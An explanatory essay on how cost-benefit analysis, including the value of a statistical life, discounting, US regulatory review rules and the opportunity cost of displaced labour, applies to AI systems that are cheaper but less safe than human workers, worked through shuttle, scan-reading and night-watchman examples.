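# How cost-benefit analysis should weigh AI that is cheaper but not yet safer than human workers

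## The decision and how cost-benefit analysis frames it

Cost-benefit analysis expresses a decision's gains and losses in money and compares the totals. American officials used it first for public works and later for regulation. In 1936 Congress required that a flood-control project bring "benefits to whomsoever they may accrue" larger than its estimated costs (Graham and Noe, 2026, *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*). In 1981 President Reagan ordered federal agencies to hold their regulations to a similar standard. Artificial intelligence now raises a less familiar case, in which a machine can do some kinds of paid work for less than a person costs, but no one has yet shown that it does the work as safely.

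Suppose a city runs shuttle buses. A driver costs $25 an hour, and a company offers an automated driving system for $15 an hour. With human drivers, the shuttles kill four people in every 10 million hours of service. With the automated system, the city's best estimate is six. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) Over 10 million hours, the city would save $100 million, and two more people would die.

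This system falls short of safety parity, the point at which an AI system causes no more harm per unit of work than the people it replaces. Harm has to be compared per hour because cheap buses that run three times as many hours will kill more people in total even at parity.

A system known to be less safe poses a different problem from one that nobody has shown to be as safe. The city might have long records from elsewhere that establish the two extra deaths, or it might have only a trial of one million hours in which nobody died. Such a trial is weak evidence of safety, because human drivers would average only 0.4 deaths over the same number of hours, and a system twice as dangerous would have no deaths about 45 percent of the time. The city can put a monetary value on the extra deaths if it has the long records. If it has only the trial, it faces a range of possible differences in deaths,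 including some in which the system is safer than the drivers, and it has much more reason to pay for further testing before it decides.

### The four combinations

An AI system can be cheaper or dearer than the worker, and safer or less safe.

| | AI is safer | AI is less safe |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper** | Saves money and lives | Saves money, costs lives |
| **AI is dearer** | Costs money, saves lives | Costs money and lives |

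Only two of these boxes involve a trade-off between money and safety. Rejecting a bus that costs more and kills more people doesn't take an elaborate analysis. If a bus is both cheaper and safer, people may still argue about the drivers' jobs, but they don't have to decide whether the savings justify more deaths.

Most safety regulation belongs in the bottom-left box. An agency makes firms buy better brakes or cleaner furnaces, costs go up, deaths go down, and people argue about whether the extra safety is worth the expense. *Executive Order 12866* (2025), which governs American regulatory analysis, follows the same pattern, allowing agencies to adopt a regulation only if its benefits "justify its costs". The shuttle belongs in the top-right box, where costs go down and deaths go up. If $50 million is too much to spend on preventing one death, then by the same arithmetic a saving of $50 million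 should be enough to accept one. Many people will agree with the first claim but resist the second, and whether they have a good reason is one of the main disputes about this kind of deployment.

Government does have some experience of the top-right box, because repealing an effective safety rule also saves money and costs lives.

Labelling effects as costs or benefits causes trouble when AI is cheaper but less safe. In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson (2025) recommends counting a policy's inputs, such as labour and materials, as costs and its outcomes, such as changes in the risk of death, as benefits. An offsetting effect goes in the same column as the thing it offsets, so the automated shuttle has a negative cost and a negative benefit. The labels do not change the net figure, as Robinson points out, but they do change ratios. Suppose the city saves $10 an hour and causes harm worth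 $2. Dividing the saving by the harm gives 5, which looks excellent, but dividing the negative benefit by the negative cost gives 0.2, which an unwary reader would take for a failure. In such cases it is safer to look at the difference and ignore the ratio.

### How an analysis proceeds

Analysts begin with a baseline, which is a forecast of the world without the change rather than a description of present conditions. If the city already plans to fit its human-driven buses with automatic braking, deaths under human drivers may fall from four to three before the new system arrives, which would raise the system's excess from two deaths to three.

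Analysts then set out the options, which usually include more than buying or not buying the system. The city could use it only on slow routes, add a remote human supervisor, or wait a year for the next version. *Executive Order 12866* requires agencies to consider alternatives, including doing nothing, and to explain their choice for the largest rules.

For each option, analysts trace the effects in natural units: hours, deaths, injuries, minutes of waiting. Robinson advises them to draw a flowchart from the requirement to all its possible impacts before calculating anything. They also cancel out transfers, which are payments that move money from one person to another without using anything up. This can remove large sums from the analysis. Leiserson's *Reforming regulation*, an October 2026 proposal to exempt tax and benefit rules from the cost-benefit requirement, describes a set of US Treasury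 measures against tax avoidance by large partnerships. The Treasury expected them to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one part of them, its analysis recorded only one economic effect, $163 million in lower compliance costs, because the lost tax revenue was a transfer. The same convention matters for automation, because part of what an employer saves on wages may be a transfer from workers.

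Analysts next put money values on the effects, a step called monetization. For deaths, they use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total amount of money people trade for small changes in risk that together add up to one expected death. At an illustrative VSL of $10 million, two extra deaths in 10 million hours of service come to $2 per hour. If nobody can price an effect, analysts still describe it in the analysis. The order covers costs and benefits that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider".

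Discounting puts sums from different years on one scale. An amount *X* that arrives *t* years from now counts as *X* / (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. This hardly matters for the shuttle, since the saving and the crashes happen in the same hours, but it can matter in medicine. Suppose an AI system reads scans for less than a radiologist charges and misses a tumour that kills the patient ten years later. The hospital saves money today, while each dollar of the later harm counts as 82 cents at a 2 percent rate, 74 cents at 3 percent and 51 cents at 7 percent. A high rate therefore makes a cheap system look better when its mistakes take years to cause harm.

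Analysts finish with sensitivity tests, changing the uncertain inputs to see whether the answer changes sign. If the shuttle's true excess is two deaths per 10 million hours, the city gains $8 an hour. At five deaths it gains $5, and at twelve it loses $2. If the evidence cannot rule out twelve, a report that gives only the $8 gain omits what the city most needs to know, which is that the shuttle could produce a net loss.

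### Whose valuations count

In principle, the prices come from the people affected. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit, such as a lower risk. If a passenger would pay at most 20 cents more for an hour on the human-driven bus than on the automated one, that 20 cents is her willingness to pay for the safer ride. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for a loss, such as a higher risk. If the passenger already rides the human-driven bus and the city wants to replace it, she might insist on 60 cents off the fare.

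The amount the passenger would pay to avoid the extra risk may differ from the amount she would accept to bear it, even though the risk is the same. Her income limits what she can pay, but nothing similar limits what she can demand. If ten such passengers are aboard and bear all the extra risk, the harm is $2 an hour measured by willingness to pay and $6 measured by willingness to accept. The shuttle passes the cost-benefit test on either measure, but a system that saved $5 an hour would pass only on the first. Replacing a safer worker with a riskier machine imposes a loss, which seems to call for willingness to accept, but according to Robinson, the VSL comes from estimates of individual willingness to pay.

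Analysts add up gains and losses across different people using the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, even if they never pay. Graham and Noe trace the test to papers that two British economists, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, published in 1939. In the shuttle case, the city gains $10 an hour and the passengers lose $2. The city could pay the passengers $2 and keep $8, so the change passes. If the dismissed driver's next job pays $5 an hour less, total losses rise to $7 and the change still passes.

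A policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Critics have objected to this since the 1940s. I.M.D. Little was among the first to argue that an efficiency test needs a separate test of distribution. Another remedy is to use distributional weights, which make a dollar count for more when a poorer person gains or loses it.

### The basic rule

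These pieces combine into a simple rule. Deploy if the saving per unit of work exceeds the extra harm per unit times its money value:

*s* > *h* × *V*

Here *s* is the saving per hour, *h* the extra deaths per hour and *V* the value placed on one death. Injuries and other harms add terms on the right. For the shuttle, $10 is more than $2, so the rule favours the machine.

If the driver costs $16 an hour instead of $25, the automated system, still at $15, saves only $1 an hour. It still kills two more people per 10 million hours, so the harm remains $2 an hour and the system now fails the cost-benefit test. With *V* held fixed, the less the worker costs, the closer a system of a given price must come to matching human safety before it passes.

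An option can pass the rule without being the best one. In the example with the $25 driver, if one remote supervisor can watch 25 buses at a cost of $1 per bus-hour, and this prevents the excess deaths, the city gains $9 an hour. The unsupervised system also passed the rule, but its net benefit was only $8. *Executive Order 12866* directs agencies to choose the approach with the largest net benefits, which is a stricter standard than requiring gains to exceed losses.

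Most of the disagreement is over what values to give *V*, *s* and *h*. A *V* estimated from risks people chose may be too low for risks that a city or an employer chooses for them. The true *s* depends on what the driver would do with her time if the city laid her off. The value of *h* depends on whether the system is compared with the average driver, a rested and sober one, or no bus at all, and for a new system it may be little better than a guess. The rule also has no term for time, although a system that fails this year might pass next year, possibly because it went into service and its makers learned from its crashes. It gives a dollar the same weight whether the passenger is rich or poor. Some laws and professional duties forbid trading safety for savings, whatever the result of the calculation, and some critics object to putting a price on deaths at all.

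### Who has to do the analysis

*Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires U.S. federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of every "significant" regulatory action. They must send the assessment to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews rules. A full analysis is required if a rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or would materially harm certain interests, including public health and safety. In a full analysis, the agency must quantify costs and benefits where feasible and compare alternatives.

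President Biden raised the dollar threshold to $200 million, and President Trump restored it to $100 million. Trump also extended OIRA review to independent agencies, such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission, through an amendment that the Federal Register (2025) published in February 2025. OIRA is still reviewing rules, and its *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) for July 19, 2026 lists those pending and classifies them by the $100 million definition.

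Agencies do the analysis under Circular A-4, guidance that the Office of Management and Budget, OIRA's parent, issued in 2003 and replaced in November 2023. The Trump administration withdrew the replacement in January 2025 and restored the 2003 text. The 2023 version had set a single discount rate of 2 percent and allowed agencies to use distributional weights. Agencies now report results at 3 and 7 percent again, so a death ten years after a missed tumour weighs less in a federal analysis than it did in 2024. Graham and Noe, who both worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, do not expect the single rate to return, but they are less sure that 3 and 7 percent will last. Most of the 2023 revision's peer reviewers opposed the single rate, preferring several rates to false precision.

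Agencies that are required to analyse their rules don't always do it well. Graham and Noe cite a survey by the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, which found that agencies had fully quantified costs and benefits for only two of 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013. Robinson, who has done this kind of analysis for about forty years, reports that agencies often ignore parts of the circular and sometimes give no figures for benefits.

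Since 2025 the practice has weakened most for repeals, the one kind of rulemaking that resembles the shuttle decision. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi write in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (2026) that the administration has directed agencies to cut back rules according to whether a statute requires them, without regard to costs and benefits. An October 2025 memorandum from Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, encouraged agencies to defend repeals with legal arguments instead of economic analysis, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the memorandum cuts OIRA's review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28, or to 14 where the agency considers the old rule unlawful. It also lists benefits that agencies need not quantify,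 such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". In 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on some of the health benefits of cleaner air. That November, the law professor Dan Farber complained in *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026) that agencies overlook key benefits of the rules they are rolling back.

Suppose a federal standard required a human driver in every shuttle. Repealing it would be a deregulatory action. The agency could list the bus companies' new freedom as an unquantified benefit and rely on the statute to justify the repeal, and OIRA would have four weeks to look for the two extra deaths. Courts might demand a stronger justification. Graham and Noe argue that recent Supreme Court decisions push agencies towards showing that a rule does more good than harm. They quote the court's 2015 opinion in *Michigan v. EPA* that no regulation is "appropriate"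 if it does significantly more harm than good. But the executive order doesn't give anyone the right to sue over a missing analysis.

Many AI deployments never reach that stage because they need no new rule. The order defines a regulation as an agency statement "of general applicability and future effect". A hospital that buys a scan-reading system or a firm that replaces its night dispatcher makes no such statement. An agency's approval of one company's product also seems to fall outside the definition, since it applies only to that product. The city with the shuttles is not a federal agency, so the order does not apply to it.

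In those cases the buyer, not an agency, weighs the costs and benefits, and a private buyer has reason to count only its own. Suppose a private shuttle company's drivers cost $16 an hour. An automated system would save the company $1 an hour but cause $2 an hour of harm, of which the company expects to pay 50 cents through insurance premiums and lawsuits. The company buys the system because it comes out 50 cents an hour ahead, even though society as a whole loses $1 an hour. No agency is required to calculate that loss.

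## The value of a statistical life and how much extra risk a saving can justify

The rule *s* > *h* × *V* needs a figure for *V*, the value placed on one death. The shuttle example used $10 million because it is easy to multiply. Federal transport analysts use $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, according to the version of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) that took effect in March 2026.

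Suppose a hazard gives each of 100,000 people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, so that on average one of them will die. Each would pay $142 to remove the risk. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and their money would prevent one expected death:

*V* = $142 ÷ (1/100,000) = $14.2 million

Each person in this example has priced only a small change in their own risk of death, not the life of a known person. Some of the 100,000 might pay $20 and others $500, but the calculation uses only the average.

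In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a death by the earnings the victim would have had, according to *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013), which sets out the method the department still uses. The earlier approach gave a retired person's death very little weight and produced much lower values. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) puts the economic cost of an American road death, mostly lost output and legal costs, at $1.6 million. Adding lost quality of life, valued from people's willingness to pay, raises the figure to $11.3 million. An analyst who still used the economic cost alone would accept about seven times as much extra risk for the same saving.

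### Where the number comes from

Safety isn't sold separately, so economists infer its price from other choices. Most of the American evidence comes from wages. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that pay varies with how hard or dirty the work is, and later economists applied the idea to danger. Suppose two jobs differ only in that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays 71 cents an hour more. A full-time worker in the riskier job earns an extra $1,420 a year for bearing the risk. Dividing that by 1/10,000 gives an implied value of a statistical life of $14.2 million.

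Real jobs differ in many other ways. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, a review of more than 60 studies from ten countries, point out that the most attractive jobs tend to be the best paid. A plain comparison of wages and death rates could therefore suggest that danger lowers pay. To separate the effect of danger from everything else, economists fit an equation to data on many workers, roughly:

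*w* = *a* + *b* × (worker's traits) + *c* × (job's traits) + *g* × *p* + error

Here *w* is annual pay, *p* is the yearly risk of death on the job, and the traits include schooling, experience, union membership and physical effort. The coefficient *g* is the estimate of the VSL. It measures the extra pay that goes with extra risk among otherwise similar workers and jobs. Economists call this a hedonic wage study. The estimate depends on which traits they include and on how well *p* measures the danger of each worker's own job.

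Early measures of *p* were poor. *The Value of Saving a Life*, a 1970s study by Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen, used actuarial death rates by occupation. Viscusi and Aldy note that those rates count all deaths among people in an occupation, including those the job didn't cause, and that by this measure acting is one of the most dangerous occupations. Since 1992 the Bureau of Labor Statistics has compiled a census of fatal injuries at work, which gives a much better measure.

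When the Department of Transportation revised its method in 2013, it found 15 wage studies that used the census. Trottenberg and Rivkin explain that the department dropped two because their estimates, $21.7 million and $36.2 million in 2012 dollars, looked implausibly high. It dropped four more because they measured risk by occupation alone, covered only drivers or gave no overall figure. The remaining nine ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million and averaged $9.1 million. Including the two high estimates would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. The economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote or co-wrote six of the nine, and he sat on the five-member panel that advised the department to rely on studies of this kind. Since then the department has only adjusted the $9.1 million for prices and real incomes, so today's figure of $14.2 million is still based on those nine studies.

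Surveys are the main alternative. Researchers describe a risk and ask people what they would pay to reduce it. They can state the risk accurately and ask about choices that no market offers, such as riding a bus without a driver. But the choices are hypothetical, and Trottenberg and Rivkin report that the amounts people name don't consistently rise in proportion to the risk. If people say they would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk and $150 to remove a risk five times as large, the first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second implies $3 million. Economists have also studied what people pay for safer cars, bicycle helmets and smoke detectors, but helmet buyers, for example, also pay for style and comfort, so it is hard to isolate what they pay for safety.

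### Break-even extra risk

Break-even extra risk is the added risk of death at which the monetized harm equals the money saved. Setting the two sides of the basic rule equal gives

*h* = *s* / *V*

If a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, an AI system that saves $15 an hour breaks even at about one extra death for every 950,000 hours of work ($14,200,000 ÷ $15). A full-time worker does about 2,000 hours a year, so an employer who replaced 473 full-time workers could cause one more death every year and still break even.

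That is a large risk, about 211 extra deaths a year for every 100,000 jobs replaced. By comparison, 27.7 in every 100,000 workers died on the job each year in the manufacturing industries that federal inspectors singled out as high-risk between 1987 and 1997 (Lee and Taylor, 2017, *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job*).

| Saving per hour | Hours of work per extra death | Full-time workers replaced per extra death a year |
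|---|---|---|
| $1 | 14.2 million | 7,100 |
| $5 | 2.8 million | 1,420 |
| $15 | 950,000 | 473 |
| $50 | 284,000 | 142 |
| $200 | 71,000 | 36 |

The saving can't exceed what the worker costs. If a car-park attendant costs $5 an hour, even a free AI system saves only $5 an hour, and it fails the test if it causes more than one extra death per 2.8 million hours. A system with a realistic price would save less, so the test would allow it less extra risk. A hospital that replaces a $250-an-hour specialist with a $50-an-hour system saves $200 an hour, so the test allows 40 times as much extra risk as it does for the free car-park system.

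This may seem perverse, since a patient's life is worth no less because the doctor is expensive. The cost-benefit reply is that $200 an hour can do a lot of good elsewhere, perhaps by treating other patients. That reply is only as good as the claim that the $200 is a real saving to society. A large saving also makes it easier to buy the risk back down. The hospital could spend $50 of its $200 on a human check of the system's doubtful cases. The car park has no such margin. (The comparison holds *V* fixed. Analysts use lower values in poorer countries, where labour is cheaper too.)

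For vehicles, it is easier to measure risk per mile. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02 (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, November 2026). In 2025 the first half was safer than the second, so 1.1 is still the better figure for a full year.

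A driving system that saves $1 a mile saves $100 million over 100 million miles, which offsets about seven extra deaths valued at $14.2 million each. The death rate could rise from 1.1 to 8.1 per 100 million miles before the losses exceeded the savings. A saving of 10 cents a mile would offset only 0.7 extra deaths, which would allow a rate of 1.8. Current deaths cost about 16 cents a mile, so a saving of more than 16 cents would justify a vehicle twice as deadly as the average one.

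The wage saved per mile depends on the vehicle's speed. A driver paid $15 an hour costs $1 a mile in city traffic at 15 miles an hour and 25 cents a mile on a highway at 60. Removing that wage could therefore justify up to seven extra deaths per 100 million miles for a city taxi, but fewer than two for a highway truck.

### Adding injuries and damage

These figures count only deaths, so they overstate how much extra risk a saving can justify. The department values injuries as fractions of the VSL. Analysts rate each type of injury by the severity and duration of the health loss, then group the injuries into five levels below death. The dollar values below multiply the fractions from Trottenberg and Rivkin by a VSL of $14.2 million.

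| Injury | Fraction of VSL | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million |

Suppose the automated shuttle kills no more people than the drivers do but causes one more serious injury in every million hours. The extra injuries cost about $1.50 an hour. Where the driver costs $16 an hour and the system saves only $1 an hour, the shuttle fails the cost-benefit test because of the injuries alone.

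Nonfatal injuries account for more of the harm from road crashes than deaths do. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that crashes in 2019 killed 36,500 people, injured 4.5 million and damaged 23 million vehicles, doing $1.37 trillion of harm. Deaths made up 30 percent of that total and nonfatal injuries 61 percent. Most of the remainder came from crashes that damaged vehicles but hurt nobody. Property damage across all crashes was $115 billion.

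Dividing $1.37 trillion by 36,500 deaths gives $37.5 million of harm per death. The VSL was then $10.9 million. If all the components have grown in line with it, the harm per death is now about $49 million. That assumption is rough, because repair bills and medical costs have their own trends, but it is good enough to show the size of the change.

| Saving | Extra deaths at break-even, counting deaths only | Extra deaths at break-even, if injuries and damage rise in step |
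|---|---|---|
| $15 an hour | 1 per 950,000 hours | 1 per 3.3 million hours |
| $1 a mile | 7.0 per 100 million miles | 2.0 per 100 million miles |
| 10 cents a mile | 0.7 per 100 million miles | 0.2 per 100 million miles |

Counting more than deaths, present-day crashes cost about 54 cents a mile, so a saving of 10 cents a mile justifies a vehicle about 19 percent more dangerous than average. Counting deaths alone, the same saving would justify one 64 percent more deadly. The fuller count therefore reduces the extra risk that the saving can justify by a factor of about three and a half.

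An automated vehicle may have a different mix of crashes from a human driver. If it brakes hard whenever a situation is uncertain, it may cause many rear-end collisions but few deaths, and estimating total harm from the death rate would then give too low a figure. An analyst with enough crash data should count each kind of injury separately.

### Why the value holds only for small risks

Multiplying by a VSL assumes that money and risk stay in proportion. Trottenberg and Rivkin assume that someone who would pay $1,000 to cut her annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000 would pay $5,000 for a cut five times as large, but they add that this assumption breaks down when the payment becomes a substantial part of her income. At a VSL of $14.2 million, a 1 in 100 risk would come to $142,000, which is more than most people earn in a year, and certain death would come to $14.2 million, which almost nobody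 would accept.

Wage data are also limited because the people who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, and the wages in those jobs reflect what it takes to attract them. A cautious office clerk would want more than the going rate to join a logging crew. Viscusi and Aldy conclude that the estimated trade-off applies to small changes around the risk a worker has already chosen, and that it can't be used to determine how much pay a particular worker would need to accept a large increase.

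It therefore matters how an AI system spreads its risk. Suppose a system causes two extra deaths among two million passengers, so that each passenger bears an extra risk of one in a million, worth $14.20. Suppose a scan-reading system also causes two extra deaths, but among 200 patients with a rare condition that it handles badly, so that each patient bears an extra risk of 1 in 100. Multiplying two deaths by $14.2 million gives $28.4 million of harm in both cases, but the wage evidence supports that figure only for the passengers, and it is probably much too low for the patients.

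### Why agencies use one value for everyone

People differ in what they would pay for safety, and economists have estimated separate values by age, sex, race, income and immigration status. The Department of Transportation instead applies a single national value. Trottenberg and Rivkin explain that transport rules affect a broad cross-section of the public and that the department prefers a single value "partly for policy reasons". One such reason could be that willingness to pay rises with income, so if the city valued each neighbourhood's safety separately, it could improve its cost-benefit results by sending the least safe buses to the poorest districts.

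Using a single VSL for everyone can also reject services that the people bearing the risk would welcome. For a low-income passenger whose own trade-offs imply a VSL of $7.1 million, an extra one-in-a-million risk of death is as bad as losing $7.10. She would accept that risk if the automated service saved her $10, but an analysis that used a VSL of $14.2 million would value the risk at $14.20 and reject the service.

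In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission departed from the single value by issuing guidance that set a VSL of $26 million for people under 18, twice the adult figure, for use in sensitivity tests. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission said that the doubling rested on only four surveys, half of them outside the United States and none about consumer products. It objected to a value that would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday. It also wanted to match other agencies, feared that courts would strike down rules that relied on the higher figure, and worried about seeming to inflate the benefits of regulation. An outcry in 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value for people over 65, was part of the background. Agencies have avoided a "senior discount" ever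 since.

The commission showed that the case for doubling the value for children was weak, but the evidence is too thin to settle whether parents value a child's safety more than their own. The better argument for a single value is that it is harder to manipulate. With a doubled value, a system that drives a school bus and saves $15 an hour would break even at one extra child's death per 1.9 million hours. With a single value, it would break even at twice that rate, the same limit as for a bus full of commuters.

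### Do wages show what safety is worth?

The $14.2 million depends on the claim that dangerous jobs pay more because workers demand it. The economist Peter Dorman has disputed this since the 1990s. In *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, Dorman and Hagstrom (1998) reanalyzed American survey data from 1982 and added information about workers' industries, which greatly changed the estimated extra pay for danger. Their strongest finding was that nonunion workers in dangerous jobs probably earned less than comparable workers in safer ones.

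Industry matters because a dangerous workplace, such as an oil refinery, may also be very profitable and share some of the profit with its workers. An equation that leaves out industry will then treat some of that shared profit as pay for danger.

Dorman and Les Boden extended this criticism in a report for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. They argue that the wage method works only if workers know the risks and can easily find another job. In practice, employers have reason to hide hazards, and unemployment makes quitting costly. Researchers usually assign each worker the average risk for an industry or occupation, which may differ greatly from the risk at that worker's own plant. These studies also leave out deaths from occupational disease, which are much more common than fatal accidents.

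Studies have found that white, native-born, unionized and higher-paid workers get more extra pay for dangerous work than Black, immigrant, nonunion and lower-paid workers do. Dorman and Boden attribute this to the second group's weaker bargaining power, which is much easier to believe than the idea that immigrants and Black workers care less about dying.

These criticisms imply errors in different directions. Leaving out industry profits would make the VSL too high, while ignoring unemployment would make it too low. Bender and Mridha studied pay for the risk of injury in *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials* and found that estimates which ignore local unemployment can be much too low. If dangerous jobs paid no premium at all, the sensible conclusion would be that wages don't show how much workers value their lives, not that workers place no value on them.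 So even if Dorman is entirely right, the city has no reason to think that $14.2 million is too high rather than too low.

Lee and Taylor offer the most persuasive reply, and they accept much of the case against the older studies. They say poor risk data and omitted variables have "plagued" the field, whose estimates run from $1 million to more than $23 million. Their own study uses surprise inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Between 1987 and 1997, OSHA chose manufacturing plants at random within groups of similar industry, size, location and recent inspection history. A profitable or well-run plant was therefore no more likely to be inspected than a similar plant that was struggling. The inspections often took days, workers could see them happening, and employers had to fix most violations within 30 days. Lee and Taylor linked the inspection records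 to confidential census data on 65,700 plants and followed deaths and wages over time.

Inspections cut the risk of death by about half, and production workers' wages afterwards were 2 to 3 percent lower than they would have been. These figures give a rough VSL. Halving a death rate of 27.7 per 100,000 prevents about 14 deaths per 100,000 workers a year. If the workers earn, say, $40,000 a year, a 2.5 percent fall in pay is $1,000, and dividing that by 14/100,000 gives a VSL of about $7 million. Lee and Taylor estimate $6 million to $8 million with the full data, and $8 million to $10 million in 2016 dollars when they include fringe benefits. The U.S. Department of Transportation's figure for 2016 is $9.9 million, near the top of that range. Lee and Taylor also allow each detailed industry its own wage trend, which deals with Dorman and Hagstrom's main objection.

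The study's estimate for deaths alone may be too high, because an inspection that prevents deaths also prevents crushed fingers and burns, and workers may accept lower pay for those improvements too. Wages might also fall because a plant is recovering what it has just spent on fines and machine guards. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who finds Dorman's case convincing, reopened the dispute in January 2026 with a blog post, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*. Dorman appears to have replied beneath it, objecting that Lee and Taylor do not show how the wage cuts came about. He asks whether they fell mainly on new hires and requests at least a few documented examples of plants where an inspection led to safer work and then to lower pay. He accepts that extra pay for danger is plausible on Alaskan fishing boats, where the risks are vivid and good crew are scarce.

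Lee and Taylor's findings make it hard to maintain that danger never raises pay. Their evidence that workers made informed choices is weaker, because wages responded to a large and visible improvement in safety, which does not establish that workers knew the odds before or after it. Factory workers in the 1990s may also have weighed risk differently from people who ride an automated bus today.

A city can often decide without settling the argument over the VSL. Trottenberg and Rivkin suggest calculating a "break-even" VSL, at which a decision's costs and benefits would be equal, and asking whether it is plausible. For the shuttle, with its two extra deaths, the break-even VSL is $50 million if it saves $10 an hour and $5 million if it saves $1. Under the department's guidance, as Blincoe and colleagues describe it, analysts should test values 40 percent below and above the central one, which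 are now $8.5 million and $19.9 million. Counting deaths alone, the shuttle passes the cost-benefit test at both values if it saves $10 an hour and fails at both if it saves $1. With the automated system priced at $15 an hour, the choice between these values changes the result only if a driver costs between about $16.70 and $19, a saving of about $1.70 to $4.

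## What the saving is worth when the labour replaced is cheap

So far, the saving *s* in the basic rule has been the buyer's saving, which is the wage it stops paying minus the price of the system. The buyer can save more than society does, because part of its saving may be a loss to the worker.

Suppose a firm pays a night watchman $15 an hour to look out for fires, and an AI system will do the job for $2. In his next-best job, the watchman would earn $10 an hour and produce $10 worth of services. The firm saves $13 an hour and the watchman loses $5, so society gains $8. The other $5 of the firm's saving is a transfer from the watchman. Counting resources instead of money also gives $8, because society gets $10 of new work and uses $2 of computing. The $10 is the opportunity cost of labour, the value of what a worker would produce if released from the present job.

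The extra risk at which the AI breaks even shrinks in proportion to the saving. If a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, a saving of $13 an hour offsets one extra death per 1.1 million hours, and a saving of $8 offsets one per 1.8 million. An analyst who used the firm's figure of $13 instead of $8 would accept about 60 percent too much extra risk.

If the watchman finds no other job, his time is worth what he gets from using it at home, perhaps to look after his children or repair the roof. Economists estimate this value from the reservation wage, the lowest pay at which someone would take a job. In *Public Policy Induced Changes in Employment*, Haveman and Weimer (2015) value the time at half of former pay in their worked examples, although they cite studies that put the reservation wage at 80 to 90 percent of the market wage.

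| What the watchman does next | Value per hour | Society's saving per hour | Hours per extra death at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally valuable work | $15 | $13 | 1.1 million |
| A worse job | $10 | $8 | 1.8 million |
| No job, free time worth half his wage | $7.50 | $5.50 | 2.6 million |
| No job, free time worth nothing | $0 | –$2 | None allowed |

In the last row, the firm still saves $13 an hour, but society spends $2 an hour on work that an idle worker could have done at no cost to anyone. For society to break even, the system would have to prevent one death every 7.1 million hours.

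The correction matters most where the saving is small. The city saved $1 an hour when it replaced the shuttle driver, who cost $16 an hour, with a system that cost $15. If her next job pays $14.50 an hour, society loses 50 cents an hour, even without counting crashes.

### Why job loss rarely appears in the analysis

Standard practice assumes full employment, where a worker who loses one job soon finds another that pays about the same, because pay reflects what she can produce. The employer's saving is then also society's, and job loss needs no separate entry. Haveman and Weimer calculate that, at full employment, releasing an employee who costs $40,000 a year benefits society by $39,600 over the following year, which is her whole compensation less $400 for the time she spends looking for work.

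Analysts also have trouble predicting a policy's net effect on jobs. A clean-air rule may eliminate jobs at a steel mill and create others at the company that makes the mill's filters. Haveman and Weimer describe two studies of environmental rules in the 1980s that found almost no net change in employment.

Masur and Posner argue in *Regulation, Unemployment, and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that agencies should predict how much unemployment a rule will cause and include a money value for it in their cost-benefit analyses, possibly more than $100,000 per worker. According to Haveman and Weimer, the $100,000 figure is for a worker who earned $50,000 a year and covers only the worker's own losses. Masur and Posner allow up to $160,000 more for harm to others and other social costs, most of it from higher mortality. Legal Planet's *Accounting For Job Loss* (2015) accepts the principle, for regulations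 and "everything else too", provided someone can measure the effect reliably.

Haveman and Weimer also think job loss belongs in the analysis when unemployment is high, but they get a much smaller number. They assume an unemployment rate of about 10 percent, 30 weeks without work, and then pay 6 percent below its former level for six years. These losses equal 95 percent of a year's compensation. Job hunting, stigma, harm to the worker's children and treatment for depression bring the total to 123 percent. Subtracting the value of the worker's free time leaves a net cost of 73 percent, or $29,200 for the employee on $40,000. Standard practice would have recorded a gain of $40,000. Haveman and Weimer suspect that even this figure of 73 percent is too high.

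Their main complaint about Masur and Posner is that the $100,000 figure comes from studies of mass layoffs, in which long-serving employees in one place lost their jobs all at once. Most regulations cause only a few job losses, spread around the country. Automation may be more like a mass layoff, though. If the AI watchman works well, every warehouse owner in the city will want one, and the human watchman will have no similar job to move to. But he probably has less seniority to lose than the workers in those studies.

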